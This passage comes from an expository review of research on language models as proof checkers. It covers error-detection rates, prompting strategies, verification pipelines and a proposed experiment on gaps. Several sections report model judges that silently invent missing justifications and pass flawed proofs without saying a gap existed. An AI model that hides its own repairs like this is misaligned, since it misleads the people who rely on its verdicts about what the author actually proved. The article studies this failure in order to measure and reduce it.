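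Both methods still miss many errors. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, eight runs of either method found around 90% of the incorrect steps in the solutions from *Hard2Verify*, and pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, eight runs of either method missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Barkallah and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which referees had found 24 errors, including at least one key relation asserted without argument. A single run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of these errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary judge.

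### Repairs that judges do not report

People who read a proof often fill gaps without noticing, and model judges appear to do the same. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, the model QwQ-32B derives "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the model judges passed it. *LogicGraph* calls this a gap-filling bias. The problem included the rule, so a human grader might have forgiven the omission, but the judges did not report that anything was missing.

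Naik and colleagues found the same habit in models that judge olympiad proofs. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models (two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5) on proofs that human experts had graded. The judges saw only the problem and the proof. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting.

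Balanced accuracy does not show which kind of error a judge makes. The smaller models did worse than the larger ones almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

Naik and colleagues read the explanations for these false acceptances and found two common failures, both of which occurred in all the models. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and endorsed it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted an invalid combination of inequalities without examining it. In other cases the judge invented the missing justification and passed the proof without reporting the gap. In their example, the proof had an incomplete case analysis.

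Even if a judge invents a correct justification for a missing step, its verdict is misleading because the author never gave that argument. How serious this is depends on the grading standard. In two of their three collections, Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if human graders had given it full marks, so a proof that lost one point for a gap that could be filled counted as flawed. Some of the false acceptances may therefore be disagreements about how much of the argument a proof must include.

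### Asking the judge for a repair

Naik and colleagues used Claude Code, a coding agent, to search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the errors it had been missing. One of the twelve resulting prompts uses the judge's tendency to fix proofs, with instructions to try to repair the proof and reject it if the repair requires specific changes.

An earlier example was the false step that N = 4p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 1 clearly has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. A judge that can prove the theorem correctly might fill the gap with part of its own proof and pass the step. If the prompt asks for a repair, the same judge may suggest replacing N with 4(p₁p₂⋯pₙ)² + 1, because every prime factor of that number leaves remainder 1. Since this is a specific change to the proof, the judge has to reject the original.

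The prompt helps less with the other failure, because a judge that repeats the flawed reasoning finds nothing to repair. It also leaves unclear how to treat true steps that lack a reason. Naik and colleagues describe it as rejecting proofs that need non-trivial fixes, but its wording lets the judge accept a proof only if the proof needs no repairs and every step is "valid as written". The "clearly" sentence about remainder 3 is valid as written, yet a judge could reasonably count adding its missing lines as a repair.

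The search for prompts used 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones. At least one of the twelve prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error in 137 of the flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini had labeled the errors with access to reference solutions, and Naik and colleagues inspected only 15 of its 140 annotations. However, the prompts also made the judge reject sound proofs, with false rejection rates of up to 37.3% for single prompts on a larger set of 1,000 proofs.

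To reduce both kinds of error, Naik and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B judge each proof 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. The false acceptance and false rejection rates on the 1,000 proofs were then both 14%. Combining the criteria in one long prompt worked no better than an ordinary prompt.

### The price of strict instructions

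Naik and colleagues tested a version of Huang and Yang's instructions. False acceptances fell close to zero for most models, but false rejections rose so much that the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting dropped by 27.3 points.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tested Huang and Yang's instructions on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With Huang and Yang's instructions, it accepted 87.1% of the correct proofs, and 57.6% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

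Suppose the judge reads enough proofs to include 100 correct ones. With the general prompt, it accepts practically all 100, along with about 447 flawed proofs. With the strict instructions, it accepts 87 correct proofs and about 64 flawed ones. The strict instructions prevent about 380 false acceptances and cause 13 false rejections. That is worthwhile if a person would have to read every accepted proof, but not if correct proofs are rare and rejecting one is a serious loss. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, for example, sets a limit on false rejections before trying to reduce false acceptances.

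Checking a proof one step at a time can make a judge stricter or more lenient. When Mahdavi and colleagues rejected every proof with a rejected step, false rejections rose and overall accuracy fell. Small error rates add up over many steps. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, will reject about a quarter of sound nine-step proofs (1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.24). Barkallah and colleagues also had a judge assess one step at a time, with the whole solution in view. It flagged fewer sound steps but missed more errors.

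Both papers describe these results as higher precision and lower recall, but the judge became stricter in Mahdavi and colleagues' study and more lenient in Barkallah and colleagues' study. Mahdavi and colleagues count "correct" as the positive result, so their "false negative" is a false rejection, while for Barkallah and colleagues it is a false acceptance. The results do not conflict, because one study counted whole proofs and the other counted steps.

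Repeating a check helps only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. Huang and Yang accept a solution after five favourable checks in a row, and report that in their experience the judge seldom misses a critical error. But Mahdavi and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 48 proofs by a weaker model, all with critical errors, and it accepted seven. Neither a majority vote over five verdicts nor a correct solution in the prompt fixed this. If GPT-5's mistakes had been independent and equally likely for each proof, a majority vote would have passed only about one of the 48, so it was probably making the same mistakes each time.

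### Expanding each step before accepting it

Huang and Yang forbid the judge to fill gaps, whereas Sun requires it to fill every gap in writing before accepting a step. Sun's judge writes a longer argument for the step's assertion and sorts the facts it uses into three lists: Γ for facts from the proof itself, Σ for outside results and 𝒯 for routine background such as arithmetic.

Sun's example is the step "a² is even, so a is even" in the proof that √2 is irrational. Γ contains "a² is even" and the unstated fact that a is a whole number. Σ contains the rule that if n² is even, then n is even. The judge may accept the step only after proving this rule or giving a precise source for it. If an author made the same inference about numbers of the form a + b√−5, the judge would have to write down the rule "if 2 divides x², then 2 divides x" and look for a proof or source, but the rule is false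 for these numbers.

The judge is not allowed to replace the author's inference with a different argument. This rule is meant to prevent the unreported repairs that Naik and colleagues observed, but no program enforces it, so the method depends on the model following its instructions.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Every judge used GPT-5.4, in most cases through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The table gives averages over three runs. A judge got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also located a faulty step.

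| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex, expanding each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's method made no false acceptances (which Sun calls false negatives) and three false rejections, while plain sentence-by-sentence reading made one false acceptance and two false rejections. A difference of one proof for each type of error is weak evidence that the three lists help. The sentence-by-sentence judge also recorded unresolved steps and rechecked suspected faults, and those features may account for much of the improvement over reading the whole proof at once.

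Ten invalid proofs are also too few to establish a low false acceptance rate. A method that accepted a quarter of all invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time.

All three simpler methods repeatedly accepted one invalid proof. It used a rule about the *Euler characteristic*, which for a finite shape is the number of points minus edges plus faces, and so on. If one finite shape covers another twice over, it has two pieces for each piece of the other, so its Euler characteristic is twice the other's. The proof applied this rule to an infinite shape, where the pieces cannot be counted and the rule can fail. Many of the published errors described earlier also came from using a familiar rule outside its usual setting.

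Sun's judge rejected this proof in all three main runs, but in ten further runs on a shortened version, it rejected the proof nine times and once passed the false step without checking it carefully. It also called the step flawed for contradicting earlier statements, which is a poor reason because the step was part of a proof by contradiction, where the aim is to reach a contradiction.

The First Proof problems and discussions of their solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them or found them online. Sun discarded and repeated any run whose logs mentioned First Proof. As a further check, Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or non-trivial gaps, and it judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini was trained on material from the challenge, but the experiment cannot rule out that a simple request to a different model works better than Sun's elaborate procedure.

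### Conventions that proofs leave unstated

Sun attributes all three of the method's false rejections to unstated conventions of a specialty. One was the proof whose author assumed that certain groups are linear. The other two concerned kernel matrices, tables of numbers that record how similar pairs of data points are. The problem specified a *positive semi-definite* matrix, which can have zeros on its diagonal. The proof inverted entries one at a time, which is impossible for a zero. Specialists assume that the diagonal entries of a typical kernel matrix are positive, so the experts who approved the proofs did not treat this as a fault.

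The judge correctly objected that the text left out a premise. A referee from a neighbouring field might have raised the same objection, but could have asked the author about it. When Sun gave the judge the linearity assumption and an outline of the reference solution, the judge first raised a mistaken objection because a source it had found online stated a formula differently. It then withdrew that objection and accepted the proof about groups.

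A judge that relies on a convention and a judge that makes an unreported repair both add a premise that the author did not write. To pass the proof about groups, a judge has to add that the groups are linear, just as the judges in *LogicGraph* added the missing rule. Whether such an addition is legitimate depends on what the proof's intended readers take for granted, not on logic alone. A judge will reject sound proofs in fields with many unwritten conventions if it may not add any premises, and will pass proofs that no specialist would accept if it adds them freely.

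A judge could instead list every premise it had to add and let a specialist decide. Sun's instructions come close to this by having the judge mark a step as conditional when it depends on an outside fact that the judge has not confirmed. But the judge must still accept or reject the proof, so someone who reads only the verdict does not learn that a single convention was in doubt.

### Newer results on proof grading

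Researchers have also set different rules for omissions when they use model judges to grade large numbers of proofs. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on research in theoretical computer science, tells its judge to tolerate trivial omissions such as "the rest follows by simple algebra" and to reject critical gaps. The grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) warns the judge that language models often bluff and, like INSAIT's guide for human judges, does not excuse leaving out heavy algebra. A proof that ends by leaving a long calculation to the reader could pass under one set of instructions and fail under the other.

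Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave language-model judges a correct proof and a marking guide along with the proof to be graded. Two cheap open models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grayzel then combined three cheap judges. Humans had failed 14.5% of the proofs that all three accepted, and a majority vote rejected 8.8% of the proofs that humans had passed.

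The judge in *TCS-BENCH* also has a correct proof to consult, and accepts a solution if at least three of four calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash accept it. According to *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, this judge was over 90% accurate on 100 expert-labeled proofs. *TCSAlgBench* uses three GPT-5.5 judges without a reference proof. All ten proofs they accepted were correct, but this does not show how many correct proofs they rejected.

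Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, use GPT-OSS-120B to screen out incomplete solutions. Each step has to follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4 on 200 solutions, resolved the disagreements by hand and estimated its accuracy at 93.5%. As with pairs of human judges, this method cannot reveal gaps that both models missed, so the true accuracy may be lower.

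Planting errors in correct proofs avoids that problem. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted faults such as unjustified uses of a lemma into solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Their grades matched 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

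Using a proof assistant does not eliminate false rejections, because a model still has to translate the written proof. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' steps into Lean and distinguishes wrong proofs from incomplete ones. Of 137 student proofs, 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete, and 56 were correct and complete. The system marked 11 of those 56 as wrong and another four as incomplete, a false rejection rate of 27%.

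Newer models are better at proving theorems, but their ability to judge proofs may not have improved as much. Kong and colleagues found that frontier models missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and that the models' strengths in writing proofs did not match their strengths in checking them.

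## Testing whether checkers pass gaps they cannot fill

When a checker passes a step with a gap, the verdict alone does not show whether they found the missing argument or relied on something else. One line of reasoning suggests that nothing else will do:

1. To know that the step is sound, the checker has to fill the gap.
2. Filling the gap means proving the missing lemma.
3. Proving the lemma takes the skill that produced the step.

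If all three premises hold, only someone as competent as the author can properly check an incomplete proof, so a weaker model cannot safely check a stronger one's work. The second premise is true almost by definition, but the first and third have exceptions.

### Ways to know a step without proving it

A student can look up unique factorization and use it correctly without being able to prove it. Sun's procedure accepts such citations but also requires the model to explain why the cited result applies, because a model that searches freely may use a true theorem where its conditions fail. Someone who cites Euclid's lemma for numbers of the form a + b√−5 makes this mistake. A checker who cites a lemma therefore doesn't have to prove it, but still has to understand its conditions.

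The first premise also concerns only sound steps. A checker can reject a false lemma with one counterexample. For example, one line of arithmetic confirms that 2 divides the square of 1 + √−5 but not the number itself. Finding the counterexample may be hard, but it is a different task from proving a lemma.

The checker can read the step on the page, whereas the author had to think of it, so the third premise is wrong that checking repeats the author's task. This difference is partly why the models in Xie and colleagues' experiment did much better on single gaps than on whole exercises.

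Filling someone else's gap can also be harder than writing a proof from scratch. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on problems in propositional logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs for 94% of the problems in one task, but in another it correctly completed only 75% of proofs that had parts removed. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that someone writing a proof can choose any route, while someone filling a gap has to work out the purpose of the remaining lines. The two tasks used different problems, which may explain some of the difference. An author who never worked out the omitted argument has not shown that they can fill the gap either.

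These objections do not refute a narrower claim. A checker with no source to cite and no reason to trust the author can know that a step with a gap is sound only by finding an argument for it. Finding one may be easier or harder than the author's work.

### Whether better solvers are better checkers

If checking an incomplete proof takes problem-solving skill, better solvers should be better checkers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The 2,347 mathematics problems had definite final answers, so it was clear which solutions were wrong. On average, better solvers were better judges, and the correlation between solving and judging ability was above 0.9 for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the strongest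 solvers.

The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. When they rejected correct solutions to hard problems, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A checker who cannot reproduce the author's work may therefore reject it even when it is correct.

How often checkers rejected wrong solutions depended on the strength of the model that wrote them, but not consistently on the difficulty of the problem. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradict themselves, while stronger ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. All 15 models are now old. The wrong solutions also had wrong answers, unlike a flawed proof of a true theorem, whose conclusion is correct.

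Pandit and colleagues report a more hopeful result. They had three models check their own solutions to the problems in *Hard2Verify*, and each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this standard is easy to beat. A model that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so a model does better if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. If most of its steps were wrong, it could do this by rejecting everything.

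### Judging an error that someone has named

Checking is easier when someone has already pointed to a possible fault. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026), Fan Nie, Haotian Ye and colleagues measured the difference by comparing GPT-OSS-120B's judgements of whole research-level proofs with its judgements of single named errors. People had labelled the proofs valid or invalid.

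The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a judge scores each proof, with higher scores favouring rejection, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen invalid proof scores higher than a randomly chosen valid one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged a proof together with a specific proposed error. These figures are not exactly comparable, because the second is calculated over pairs of a proof and a proposed error, and one proof can appear in several pairs.

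Nie and colleagues built a system called OSVerify around this difference. Its first stage searches the whole proof for errors, then splits it in two and searches each half, then splits the halves again. Its second stage decides whether each proposed error is serious, minor or not an error. The system rejects a proof if the second stage confirms a serious error.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 judgements of the whole proof by the same model, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Across three collections, OSVerify sent 46% fewer invalid solutions to human reviewers than the vote did. Training the second stage on examples of serious and harmless errors raised the reduction to 57%. They chose the rejection thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured the results, so the reductions may be somewhat smaller on new solutions.

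How much reading OSVerify saves a reviewer depends on how rare valid solutions are. On problems from the Putnam competition, voting rejected 38.4% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 70.4%. If one solution in ten is valid and both methods wrongly reject 5% of the valid ones, a reviewer who reads only the accepted solutions reads about 6.8 for each valid one with voting and 3.8 with OSVerify.

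Nie and colleagues also ran the system on 11 OpenAI preprints, using frontier models. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions remained valid after revision. OSVerify also found a mistake in a separate paper on a number theory conjecture that both people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that the method can find mistakes in current research, but not how many it misses.

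OSVerify rejected about 85% of the invalid solutions from *Hard2Verify*, and training its second stage brought no improvement. The second stage can only confirm errors that have already been identified, and the first stage had not identified a serious error in most of the invalid solutions that OSVerify failed to reject.

Naming a gap may also help a judge less than naming a false statement. The objection "2 divides the square of 1 + √−5 but not the number itself" contains everything the judge needs. If the objection is "the author gives no reason why p divides n", the judge still has to find out whether a reason exists. The AUROC of 0.90 is for named errors in general and does not separate these two kinds of objection.

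### Studies that come close to a direct test

Testing whether checkers pass gaps they cannot fill requires giving the same checker the same gap twice, once to judge and once to fill. Arkoudas and Batzoglou come closest, because they had the same 24 models both check proofs and fill gaps. In the checking task, the models read 300 proofs, half of them correct, and had to find the first error in each incorrect one. In the gap-filling task, they had to complete 200 correct proofs from which Arkoudas and Batzoglou had removed about two thirds of the text on average. A program graded the answers and overlooked small slips in notation.

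| Model | Correct yes-or-no verdicts | Correct verdicts, with any error located | Gapped proofs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 79% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 79% | 68% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 60% | 7% |

The strongest models check proofs and fill gaps about equally well, but the weaker ones check much better than they fill. However, the proofs they checked were complete and gave the rule for each inference, so the models had no missing argument to find. The results show that a model can check a complete proof without being able to write its parts, but they don't show what o4-mini would do with a proof it could not complete.

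The same experiments suggest that a model's verdict on a step depends on the context in which it encounters the step. Models often wrote an invalid inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when shown it alone. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that narrower questions are easier to judge, and it means that a checker's passing a step inside a long proof is weak evidence of how it would judge that step alone.

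In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) came closer to testing how checkers judge solutions with missing steps. They used a reward model trained on the PRM800K labels to score pairs of solutions to competition problems, one by a model that could run code and one by the same model without that tool. From pairs where both solutions had passed, they deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps at random and scored them again. After the largest deletion, the reward model still gave both solutions in a pair the same verdict 81% of the time.

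The paper reports agreement rather than how many solutions still passed, because it was meant to check whether deletions would affect its comparison of the two kinds of solution. With an agreement rate of 81%, the share of solutions that passed despite their missing steps could be anywhere from 9.5%, if every matching pair failed, to 90.5%, if every matching pair passed. The paper also did not ask the reward model to fill the gaps, which the model could not have done because it only gives scores.

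### A test that would answer the question

A direct test could work like this:

1. Collect proofs in which every step has a verified argument, such as one that a proof assistant has accepted.
2. Make true gaps by deleting the proof of a lemma and leaving its statement in place with the word "clearly".
3. Make false gaps by replacing a lemma with a false one that looks similar and has a known counterexample.
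4. Show each checker a mixture of the two, but never both versions of one proof, and record whether they pass the lemma.
5. Later, ask the same checker to prove or refute each lemma, without revealing which ones are true.
6. Have a proof assistant grade the answers, or experts who have not seen the verdicts.

One example is the theorem that 3 is not the square of a ratio of two numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. The size of a + b√−5 is again a² + 5b².

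> Clearly, if 3 divides the square of a number of this form, then 3 divides the number. Suppose that x² = 3y², where x and y are nonzero numbers of this form, and choose them so that x has the smallest possible size. By the first sentence, x = 3z for some z of this form. Then y² = 3z², and y has a smaller size than x, which contradicts the choice.

Replacing every 3 with a 2 gives the false version, in which the lemma has 1 + √−5 as a counterexample. The lemma with 3 follows from the earlier calculation for primes other than 2 and 5. The theorem is still true in the false version, so a checker can't judge the lemma by knowing the result. The two proofs differ only in that digit, so a checker can't use the writing style to tell which one is sound.

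The false lemma has to be a general claim that comes before the supposition. If "2 divides x" appeared only as a step after "suppose that x² = 2y²", it would follow, because the supposition is impossible and anything follows from a contradiction. Someone could then fill the planted gap by proving the theorem another way.

All checkers also need the same instructions, which should ask whether the lemma is true and provable from the available facts. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges had to reject a proof that wrongly called a step trivial, so they might reject a step they could easily justify. Allowing "undecided" as a third answer would show whether checkers recognize which gaps they cannot fill.

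### What the numbers could show

Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker sees 100 true gaps and 100 false ones. They pass 90 of the true gaps but can later fill only 60 of the 100. Even if they passed all 60, they also passed at least 30 that they could not fill. The number could be as high as 40 if they rejected only gaps they could fill. The record for each gap would give the exact number.

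These 30 to 40 verdicts were correct, so by themselves they do not show that the checker did anything wrong. Suppose the checker passes at least 30 of the 40 true gaps they cannot fill, or 75%, but only 35 of the 100 false gaps. They can then tell true gaps from false ones to some extent without a proof, perhaps from examples or from experience with similar lemmas. If they also passed 75% of the false gaps, their approval of a gap they could not fill would be no evidence that the gap was true.

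How much harm the 35% does depends on how many gaps in real proofs are false. Suppose it is 10%. Out of 1,000 gaps, the checker would pass 810 of the 900 true ones and 35 of the 100 false ones. About 4% of the passed gaps would then be false (35 out of 845). That seems low for one gap, but a proof may have many. If a proof has 20 passed gaps and each is false independently with this probability, the chance that at least one is false is

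1 − (1 − 35/845)²⁰ ≈ 0.57.

If only 1% of gaps were false, the chance would be about 7.5%. The test cannot measure how often gaps are false, because the experimenter decides how many false gaps to plant. That rate has to come from a survey of real proofs.

The independence assumption matters too. A proof with 20 passed gaps would have 0.83 false ones on average, but a careless author probably leaves several in the same proof. If false gaps always came in groups of four, only about one proof in five would contain any. A theorem can also be true even if a lemma in its proof is false.

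Nobody can fill a false gap, so any false gaps that pass are among those the checker could not fill, and the rest are safe. If 10% of all gaps are false, between 9% and 11% of the gaps the checker passed but could not fill would be false. An editor could therefore ask the checker to mark every gap they passed without an argument, and send only those to a specialist or back to the author.

The checker could instead reject every gap they cannot fill. This would prevent all false acceptances, but they would also reject 40% of the true gaps. If their success on each gap were independent of the others, they would accept a sound proof with 20 gaps about once in 27,000 attempts, compared with about 12% of the time under their original habits.

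A test with 100 false gaps would give only an approximate pass rate. If a checker passes 35 of them, its true pass rate for false gaps could plausibly be from 26% to 44%. The chance of a false gap among 20 would then range from about 47% to 65%, even if the 10% figure were exact.

### Failing to fill a gap and being unable to

The test shows only that a checker did not fill a gap on one occasion. It might have succeeded with more time, especially since the search can grow quickly with the number of omitted inferences. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.2 filled 48% of the sampled gaps with one attempt at each and 65% with eight, while GPT-5.6-sol's rate rose from 79% to 88%. If extra attempts raised the number of gaps the invented checker filled from 60 to 77, the minimum number it passed but could not fill would fall from 30 to 13. The test should therefore allow much more time for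 filling than for judging, and the results should show how the number filled changes with the time allowed.

A checker may also know the argument but fail to write it in the required form. Claude Opus 4 completed 14% of the gapped proofs in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test, but 135 of its 200 answers did not follow the required format. A mathematician who has never used Lean would also do badly if only Lean proofs counted. People should therefore be able to answer in ordinary language, and experts should decide whether the argument is complete. Experts may disagree about gaps in a way that a proof assistant would avoid, so at least two should grade each answer.

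The opposite mistake is to count a checker as able to fill a gap when they passed the lemma without thinking and proved it only when asked. For language models, the reasoning written before the verdict gives some evidence of whether they had an argument at the time, but it may be incomplete, and Naik and colleagues found that judges sometimes invent a justification without reporting that one was missing. With people, the experimenter could ask for an argument immediately after a random sample of the verdicts. Asking after every verdict would teach them to look for an argument each time, which would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

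Planted errors may be too easy to find. If a false lemma fails for the first number a checker tries, the test will make checkers seem more careful than they are. The difference Zhou and colleagues found between weak and strong authors' errors suggests how large this effect could be. Some of the false lemmas should therefore be real mistakes by strong authors, such as those in recent preprints, as long as the checkers have not seen the corrections.

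True gaps can be unrealistic too, because authors usually leave out arguments they expect readers to find easy, while random deletion also removes hard ones. Sorting the gaps by difficulty beforehand could help. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, a project to formalize Euclid, did something similar with 311 facts that its proofs assumed. Standard automatic tactics proved 278 of them, and the project marked the other 33 as gaps. This division is only rough, since different things are hard for tactics and for people, but it would show whether checkers pass hard gaps as readily as routine ones.

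Finally, the proportion of false gaps may affect the verdicts. A referee who expects nearly every lemma to be true will read differently from one who has noticed that half are false. To test this, one group of checkers could see false gaps at a realistic rate, perhaps one in ten, while another sees equal numbers of true and false gaps. The first group would need about five times as many gaps to see as many false ones, which is feasible for language models but would take specialists weeks.
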